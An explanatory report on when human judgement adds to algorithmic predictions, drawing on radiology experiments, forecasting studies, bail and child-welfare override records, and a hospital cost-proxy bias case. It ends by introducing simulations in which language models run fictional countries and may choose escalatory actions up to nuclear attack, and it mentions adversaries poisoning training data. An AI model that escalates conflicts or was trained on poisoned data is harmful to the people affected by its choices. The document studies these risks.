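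The AI system, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays but had never received a patient's history. The treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results in that history can change what an X-ray means. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

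No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every case and treated their average opinion as the right answer. Clinical history brought participants' estimates 4 per cent closer to that answer. AI predictions made no significant difference on average, and neither type of information detectably changed the effect of the other. The five experts had also seen the histories, which the AI lacked, so the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the AI.

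The AI was still more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, so poor predictions do not explain the result. The radiologists also took its predictions into account, moving their estimates about 18 per cent closer to them. But the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also tended to help radiologists who were unsure and mislead those who had already confidently ruled the abnormality out.

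Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

The second mistake is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist considers a faint shadow and puts the probability at 10 per cent. The AI, using the same shadow, predicts 40 per cent. Going from the base rate of 20 per cent to 40 per cent multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence and gives it full weight will go from 10 to 23 per cent. But if the prediction depends entirely on the shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

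Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is correct. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would report about 16 per cent. Underweighting the AI limits the damage here. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could never make a radiologist's decision worse, because it moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move it in the wrong direction. This was the predicted effect in 22.5 per cent of the assessments, and in those, the radiologists did worse with the AI.

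People also underuse information from other people. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of participants draw balls from an urn. Participants gave their partner's draws 41 per cent less weight than their own, even when they sat next to the partner and watched. So distrust of machines cannot fully explain what the radiologists did.

An ideal decision-maker who combined the radiologist's estimate with the AI's would be more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. Real radiologists did not achieve this, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction. The answer was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom the radiologist with the AI's help. When missing a diagnosis is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Like the deferral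 methods described earlier, this rule sorts cases using only information available to the AI, so it cannot send a patient to a radiologist because of something in the patient's notes.

The radiologists received instructions and 50 worked examples, and longer training might reduce their mistakes. The AI system dates from 2019, and a newer one that could read clinical histories would leave radiologists with less information that the AI doesn't have. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that privacy law and the need to remove identifying details make it hard to assemble clinical histories for training such a system.

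### Adjusting a forecast or averaging with it

In the radiology experiment, the information available to the person and the machine overlapped in a single image. The two are easier to separate in forecasting. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will have 100 customers tomorrow, but the manager knows that a road closure, which is not in the data, will keep 40 of them away. The manager should expect 60.

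Many people instead make their own estimate and average it with the algorithm's. The manager might guess 110 customers for a normal day, subtract 40 for the closure to get 70, and then average that with the algorithm's forecast of 100 to get 85. This halves the effect of the closure, because the algorithm's forecast doesn't account for it.

If the algorithm is right about normal days, the methods compare as follows.

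| Method | Forecast with closure (true figure 60) | Error | Forecast on a normal day (true figure 100) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the algorithm | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Use the manager's own estimate | 70 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| Average the two | 85 | 25 | 105 | 5 |
| Adjust for the closure only | 60 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Averaging leaves the manager too close to the algorithm when the road is closed and too far from it when the road is open. No fixed weight solves this, because the manager's estimate should get a lot of weight when the road is closed and none when it is open. With these numbers, averaging every day beats always following the algorithm only if roads are closed on more than a quarter of days, so even a manager who knows about every closure could do more harm than good by intervening every day.

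*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) describes an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, a habit the paper calls naïve advice weighting. This increased their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent.

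Balakrishnan and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25 per cent, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In a third experiment, they reduced errors by 34 per cent by steering participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of private information.

The manager needs to know the algorithm's inputs because subtracting 40 is correct only if the algorithm has not already allowed for the closure. If it has, the manager counts the closure twice, as the radiologists did with the shadow. But the radiologists knew that their AI used only the X-ray, and they still combined the evidence badly. A likely reason is that they could not easily tell which part of their impression of the image the AI had missed, whereas a road closure is a separate fact whose effect the manager can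 estimate separately. The ally's private warning is more like the road closure, because an officer who knows that the targeting system has no diplomatic data can treat the warning as new.

An organisation can also build this approach into the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves that, when people make random errors, asking them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to reflect what they know produces more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecast. A manager who forecasts total customers can misjudge ordinary trade as well as the effect of the closure, and estimating only the adjustment avoids the error about ordinary trade.

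Designers can also change what the system outputs. Guo and Spiess (2026) argue that people may be unable to use their private information and preferences when an algorithm recommends a final action. They propose that the algorithm instead highlight the features that matter in each case, so that the person can check them. For example, a manager who sees that a forecast depends on last week's traffic has a reason to remember the closure.

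### The average result of combining people and AI

Radiology and sales forecasting could be unusually difficult. The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, which provided 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

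On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did do better than people alone, so the conclusion depends on the comparison. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis needs to know whether AI helps the doctor, while one that could let the AI decide needs to know whether adding a doctor improves on the AI alone.

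Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews will have trouble telling which of the AI's answers to reject.

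Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on tasks that involved making decisions. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, although only a small share of the experiments covered creative work. Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare experiments by whether people had private information, so their average does not estimate how combinations perform when the person knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as a road closure. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) still describes combinations that outperform both the person and the AI alone as uncommon.

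Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of language models. Ethan Goh and colleagues have since run two randomised trials in which American doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Fifty doctors made diagnoses in the first trial, published in 2024. The median score was 76 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the second trial, published in 2025, the 92 participating doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone.

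GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably do better alone. But the doctors and the model in both trials worked from the same written case, so the doctors could add only skill. In a real clinic, a doctor can see a patient limp or hear a relative contradict the patient's account. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues did have the facts but often failed to pass them on. None of these trials tests an expert who has a decisive fact and knows that the model lacks it.

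### Testing whether a person adds information

An organisation could check whether its staff have useful private information before deciding how much freedom to give them. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a person can be less accurate than an algorithm on average and still have information that the algorithm lacks.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a test that compares cases for which the algorithm has identical or nearly identical data. Suppose two patients with identical records arrive at a hospital. A doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to need treatment. This might be luck, but if it happens repeatedly, the doctor must be using information that is not in the records.

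If a doctor with no extra information admits one patient from each of ten such pairs, and only one patient in each pair needs treatment, the doctor has an even chance of choosing the right patient each time. The chance of getting at least nine right by luck is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. Alur and colleagues use a more general version of this test. They randomly swap the expert's predictions within pairs many times and check whether the real predictions fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the swapped ones.

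The test showed that emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding were using information that a standard screening score did not contain. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy might have replaced the doctors and lost that information.

A positive result shows only that the person's judgements contain relevant information that is missing from the algorithm's inputs. It does not show what that information is, or that letting the person override the algorithm would improve decisions. The radiologists' estimates, for example, helped to predict the right answer even after Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the AI's prediction, yet the radiologists combined the two badly. A negative result is also hard to interpret, since there may be too few similar cases to detect anything, or the person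 may have good information but use it inconsistently.

In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), Ziyang Guo and colleagues measure how much the extra information could be worth. They calculate the best average payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the AI's output alone, then from the AI's output and the person's judgement together. The difference is the most that anyone could gain by adding the person's judgement. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues instead study what AI advice adds to what a person already knows. In their model, people may combine the two imperfectly, so advice can make their decisions worse.

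Both tests require someone to define success first. If the payoff in the coalition example counts only military value, the ally's warning is worth nothing, because the headquarters is the best choice with or without it. The warning has value only if the payoff also counts keeping the coalition together. Alur's test would fail to detect what the officer knows if the only recorded outcome were whether the strike destroyed its target.

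### Short tasks, known answers and fixed goals

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, so participants have little time to learn when the machine is likely to be wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped questioning its findings.

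Experiments also need a right answer to score people against. A researcher can count the customers who came to the shop or ask a panel of experts about an X-ray. The choice between the headquarters and the depot has no such answer, and experts might not agree on one. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from decisions with good feedback, which are also the ones where algorithms have the most data to learn from.

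The experiments' most serious limitation for studying omitted goals is that the experimenter chooses the objective. The shop manager's task is to predict the number of customers. A manager might want to keep the shop fully stocked during the closure because elderly neighbours depend on it, but a participant who raised the forecast for that reason would score worse. The experiments therefore mostly test whether people can supply missing information rather than a missing goal.

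Agarwal and colleagues come closest to measuring people's own priorities. They compared each radiologist's probability estimates with the same person's treatment recommendations, and inferred that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. This ratio is a simple contextual judgement made by the radiologists themselves. But Agarwal and colleagues took it as given when they worked out who should handle each case. They did not test whether the ratio was good, or whether the radiologists would change it for a frail patient who could be harmed by further tests.

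Turchi and colleagues note that in fields such as urban planning and health care, people disagree about how to define the problem, and their goals change as they negotiate. A project in San Francisco suggests how software could allow for this. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes how Lian and colleagues (2025) helped the city's school district change its start times. Their software let officials explore thousands of nearly optimal timetables rather than recommending a single best one. These timetables balanced transport costs against policy constraints and the preferences of the people affected, and officials could discover what they wanted as they compared them. The new schedule saved $5 million a year and improved satisfaction among those affected. With only one district and no comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement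 came from the officials' judgement and how much from the software.

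## Records of human overrides in courts, welfare and business

Judges, social workers and managers have overridden algorithms in real cases for years, and their organisations keep records. The records cover experienced people making decisions that have consequences, which few experiments can do. But an experimenter chooses the objective and knows the right answer, and a court file may not include either, so the records are harder to interpret than experimental results.

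### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge released 80 of 100 defendants and detained the other 20, and 12 of those released missed their court date. An algorithm would also have released 80, but it would have detained ten people the judge released, six of whom missed court, and released ten the judge detained. To compare the two, a researcher needs to know how many of those last ten would have missed court, and nobody knows, because they were in jail. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from six, if none of them would have missed court, to 16, if all of them would have, compared with the judge's 12.

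Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. It also affects child protection, where an agency learns little about the families it does not visit.

One shortcut is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, which rules out the possibility that judges acted on information missing from the files. If a judge detained a man because of something alarming that is not in his file, the man is riskier than his file indicates, but under this assumption the algorithm gets credit for a good decision when it releases him.

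*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who could override a risk score. Without any assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

### When an apparent mistake is a sound decision

The other obstacle is that the decision-maker may care about things the algorithm does not predict. Suppose the jail has one free bed, and a judge must detain one of two defendants. Ana has a 30 per cent chance of missing court. She has a job and looks after two children on her own. Ben has a 20 per cent chance of missing court, and has no job or dependants. Suppose also that a missed court date does 100 units of harm, detaining Ana does 45 and detaining Ben does 15.

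| Decision | Expected harm from a missed court date | Harm from detention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain Ana, release Ben | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Release Ana, detain Ben | 30 | 15 | 45 |

Releasing Ana is the better decision on these figures. A researcher who looked only at court attendance would record it as a mistake, because the judge released the riskier defendant. This is *omitted payoff bias*, the error of evaluating decision-makers only by the outcome an algorithm predicts when they had a broader goal. The evaluation then leaves out the same goal as the algorithm.

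The judge may still lack the authority to make this choice. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, so releasing Ana for her children's sake would break the rules. Sentencing law lets judges consider more aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were consistently lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, so anyone who evaluated those sentences only by reoffending would have mistaken a policy for poor prediction.

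### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to deal with both obstacles. They used the records of several hundred thousand people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. Under state law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only that risk.

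The researchers got round selective labels by using the courts' practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can have the algorithm detain the ten it rates riskiest and compare the actual outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80. However, the algorithm can only add detentions to a lenient judge's list and cannot release anyone that judge detained.

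In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm could reduce crime, which here includes failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. These larger figures depend on estimates of what some jailed defendants would have done if released.

They then checked whether the judges had other aims. If judges had accepted more missed court dates to prevent violence, the algorithm should have done worse on violent crime, but it reduced every category of crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time, so a concern for racial equality does not explain the judges' decisions either. Checks like these are convincing for any aim that can be measured in the data. To test whether judges were protecting defendants' children, a researcher would need to know which defendants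 had children.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan allows for unknown aims in another way. He counts a judge's decisions as mistaken only if no preferences within a broad class, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain them. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share may be higher, because the test misses mistakes that unusual priorities could explain.

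After these records were made, New York passed a law that took many bail decisions away from both judges and algorithms. Since January 2020, people arrested for nonviolent crimes have generally gone free without bail, whatever their predicted risk, according to Yale Scientific. One researcher quoted in the magazine supports the change because they believe pretrial decisions should not depend on risk at all.

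### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues examined what happens when judges see an algorithm's score and can reject it, whereas the New York study compares judges with an algorithm they never saw. Their records come from a large mid-Atlantic city and cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain.

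A judge might override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by using differences between judges, whom the court assigned to shifts effectively at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their records show how almost that whole group behaves. The researchers then extended the trend across judges to estimate the results for a judge who released everyone.

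An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

About 15.9 per cent of the defendants the judges released missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent. This implies that the rate would have been only about 9 per cent among the defendants they kept in jail, who were therefore, on the whole, much safer than those they released. Releasing everybody would still have increased the total amount of misconduct. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, which led to about 13.2 cases of misconduct for every 100 people arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 if all 100 had gone free.

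The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues and were similar in experience, sex, race and political party, though former police officers were less likely to be in this group. They also treated the information in the algorithm's inputs in much the same way.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so the other information they considered was helping. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits to the algorithm's inputs and ignoring everything else.

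The records show some of the reasons. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts risk well. They also overreacted when a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on bail, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues reasonably call this evidence suggestive, since they sorted the judges by results before looking for differences.

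The weaker judges might have been pursuing other aims, although this is less likely than in most settings because the law allows only one. The researchers tested this possibility by weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

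*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that arrests are only a proxy for dangerous behaviour, since two people who behave identically may face different chances of arrest depending on where they live. When accuracy is measured by arrests, a judge who allowed for heavy policing in a defendant's neighbourhood could look less accurate than she was.

The judges also had few chances to improve on the algorithm, because they saw nearly the same information. They generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

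Fear of blame probably also affects overrides. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She suggests that judges risk less criticism for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it. A judge's decision to override can therefore depend on who will be held responsible as well as on what the judge knows.

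The city stopped using its algorithm in early 2020, when the pandemic ended the interviews that supplied some of its data. Angelova and colleagues describe this as temporary. The journal version of their study, published in 2025, reports the same split between the 90 and the 10 per cent.

### A child-abuse hotline with faulty scores

In child protection, people have more information to work from, because they hear about the family's present situation. Risk scores are also common in this field. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

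The most closely studied system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gives the worker a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the people involved. The score does not account for what the caller says.

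For a time, a software fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which it was too low, but only around 30 per cent of the others, evidently because they had noticed something the score missed. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

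Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The tool labelled cases at the top as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline them. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label, and 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake.

This is good evidence that people can make up for missing information. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the workers could do so because they still had access to the county's records, which showed the correct history, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might do less well. The study provides less evidence about whether workers improve on a properly working score, because its main measure of a good decision is agreement with the corrected score.

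### Did workers make the tool fairer?

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues concluded in 2022 that if Allegheny County had followed the tool alone, the gap between Black and white children would have been much larger than it was under the workers' decisions. Shortly afterwards, the county told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analysis. They repeated the work and published both sets of results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

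| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Tool alone: accurate decisions | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Workers with the tool: accurate decisions | 46.5% | 50.4% |

On the corrected data, the racial gap is still larger for the tool than for the workers, at 17.9 points compared with 7.1. But the accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. Selective labels are part of the difficulty. The tool predicts whether a child will end up in foster care, and sending an investigator changes that chance.

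The racial finding also calls for caution. The tool alone would have investigated 58 per cent of all the children, more than the workers did, so the comparison does not hold the number of investigations constant as the bail studies do. The tool's higher number of investigations probably does not explain the whole difference, since the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate also falls, from 1.36 for the tool alone to 1.16 for the workers. More seriously, a smaller gap need not mean better judgement, because workers who ignored the score and decided at random would have had no racial gap. Without a reliable measure of accuracy, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from insight rather than inconsistency.

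The workers reduced the racial disparity only in comparison with an automated system that the county never operated. Before the county adopted the tool, workers investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. With the tool, the gap was 7.1 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool made no significant difference to disparities.

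Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) watched Allegheny's workers make decisions and interviewed them about what they knew that the tool did not. The workers talked about the allegation itself and why somebody might be making it. For example, a parent in a custody dispute may report the other parent out of spite, and a family can build up a long record of such calls. The workers also said their job was to decide whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events up to two years away. By their account, the tool both lacked information and left out a goal. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging the workers by the tool's target to rating players on a game they are not playing.

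The screening records in these studies come from the first version of the tool, which the county rebuilt in late 2018. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers who were using the rebuilt version. Oregon abandoned a similar tool in 2022.

### A trial with real families

Comparing records from before and after a system is introduced always leaves room for other explanations. Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together* by running a randomised trial in another county's child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random subset of 4,681 cases, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that the child would be removed to foster care, but they were free to ignore it.

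Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records. This largely solves the problem of selective labels, because a child can be admitted to hospital whether or not the agency investigated the family. Among children whose cases came with a score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower. The agency chose different families to investigate but did not carry out more investigations.

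The workers investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they did not get this result by following the score. Grimon and Mills think the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history and left more time to discuss what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with the tool talked more about family structure and recent circumstances. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases and those where the team was unsure.

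They also suggest that workers were considering how much good an investigation would do, which the tool did not predict. For example, one child might have a 40 per cent risk of serious harm, which a visit would reduce only to 38 per cent because the family already gets every service available. Another might have a 20 per cent risk, which a visit would reduce to 8 per cent. The tool ranks the first child higher, but visiting the second prevents six times as much harm. A worker who chose the second child would appear to have made a mistake if the record showed only risk.

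Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than their other findings, because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide, so the trial had no group without workers' judgement. The effects on fairness are also tentative. Differences in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but this could be chance, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black. Workers with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm.

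The setting was favourable because the workers knew what went into the score, had information of their own, and had to discuss each case with colleagues. The bail judges also knew what went into their score, but they had little information of their own and little discussion with colleagues.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Sometimes the people at the end of the process can do little, because the algorithm's objective determines which cases they see. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

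Cost, the algorithm's proxy, depends on patients' access to care as well as on how sick they are. Black patients in the United States have had less access, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Of the patients the algorithm selected automatically, 17.7 per cent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 per cent if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally.

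The fault was that the algorithm's objective omitted health, so predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed it. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the fault because the patients' records also contained diagnoses and test results, which let them compare the score with actual health. Few of the other omitted goals in these studies can be checked against a second measure in this way.

Doctors had some say over who joined the programmes, and Grimon and Mills cite this study among several in which experts partly corrected an algorithm's bias. But doctors can only correct the cases that reach them, and a sick patient with a low score might never be discussed. Changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias much more. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent. This was a test on past data and does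 not show which hospitals have since adopted the change.

### Managers who overrule the software

Companies have the same problem with less at stake and usually a clearer objective. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied firms that gave job applicants a test and let managers hire against its advice. Angelova and colleagues report that managers who did this often ended up with worse hires. The measure was how long people stayed in the job, so hiring someone who did brilliant work but left after six months would count as a mistake.

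Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where software recommended which products to stock and merchants could overrule it. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profit. They raised profit for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for established and declining products. A likely explanation is that the software learns from past sales, which are plentiful for an old brake pad but scarce for a part that fits a new car model. A merchant may have heard about the newer part from customers or suppliers.

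### Average overrides and the best ones

The typical override in these records makes the measured outcome worse when the person has little information beyond what the algorithm has already used, as with the bail judge in a five-minute hearing or the merchant with an old product. Results are better when people have a separate source of facts, such as the hotline call or the county's own files, and enough time to consult it. These results depend little on how often people override. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's study departed from the score constantly, and the best judges overrode the algorithm as often as the worst.

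Limiting overrides to the best decision-makers would be difficult because individual skill is hard to measure. Judges do appear to differ in skill, since those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues consider most of the individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how good a particular judge is. An agency with fewer cases, or with outcomes that take years to appear, would find it even harder to identify its best decision-makers.

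They suggest training judges to concentrate on the few outside facts that help, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. An agency could also require a reason for each override and, after enough cases, learn which reasons tend to be right. This would pool evidence across people, so it would need fewer cases from each person. It would work for facts that recur, like a defendant's finances or a caller's malice, but much less well for a consideration that arises only once.

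## Simulated international crises

Researchers study how language models handle political and strategic context by putting them in invented international crises and recording their choices. They use simulations because real crises are rare and nobody can rerun one with a different adviser. Courts and welfare offices, by contrast, handle thousands of similar cases, so researchers can analyze their records statistically.

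These simulations bear on a claim about which parts of a decision machines can take over. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and that cheaper prediction makes data and human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They divide a decision into four parts:

- Data is information about the situation, such as images of a building.
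- Prediction fills in what the data leave out, such as whether the building is a headquarters.
- Judgement determines what is valuable, such as how much military value a commander should give up to keep an ally.
- Action carries out the choice.

Judgement in this sense is choosing w in the coalition example, and it answers the policy adviser's "should we" question. Fixing the judgement in advance works for medical diagnoses that lead to one clear treatment, but not for diabetes or depression, where the right treatment depends on the patient. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how clear the judgement is and how much data is available.

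| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon with clear orders but poor data fires on civilians |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) develops the argument. One of the paper's examples, according to Georgia Tech, is the mining company Rio Tinto, which uses self-driving trucks. The trucks have abundant maps and traffic data and need little human help unless something blocks the road, which an enemy does on purpose in war.

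Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to attack both data and judgement. An enemy can poison a system's training data, or do something that data did not include. It can also spread disinformation, choose positions that make any attack morally controversial, and try to divide an alliance. An enemy that knew how much the coalition partner cared about the town might deliberately put its headquarters there. The commander would then have to give up either the target or the ally, and better prediction would not make that choice easier.

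The argument predates the wide use of language models, and Goldfarb and Lindsay do not test it with data. They had in mind systems that classify images or forecast events. A language model will also answer questions about what a government should do, and its answer includes a trade-off, whether or not anyone chose it. Simulations can show which trade-offs models make.

### Poor objectives and poor judgement

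A model that makes a bad choice in a simulation may have received a bad objective or weighed the facts badly. To try to tell which, a researcher could vary the coalition example, first telling the model only to maximise military value, then adding the partner's warning, and then adding an instruction to keep the coalition together.

| When the model switches from the headquarters to the depot | Likely explanation |
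|---|---|
| As soon as it reads the warning | It supplies the omitted goal itself |
| Only after it also receives the instruction | The original objective was at fault |
| Never | It gives the alliance little weight, or does not understand the warning |

None of the simulations below follows this design exactly, but most of them vary the facts, the aims or both.

### Eight countries run by one model

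*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports on simulations in which language models ran eight fictional countries for 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. For each of five models, the researchers ran ten simulations that began with an invasion, ten with a cyberattack and ten with no particular event.

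The prompts gave each country a history and goals, based loosely on real countries. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it, so even the "neutral" starting point contained a conflict.

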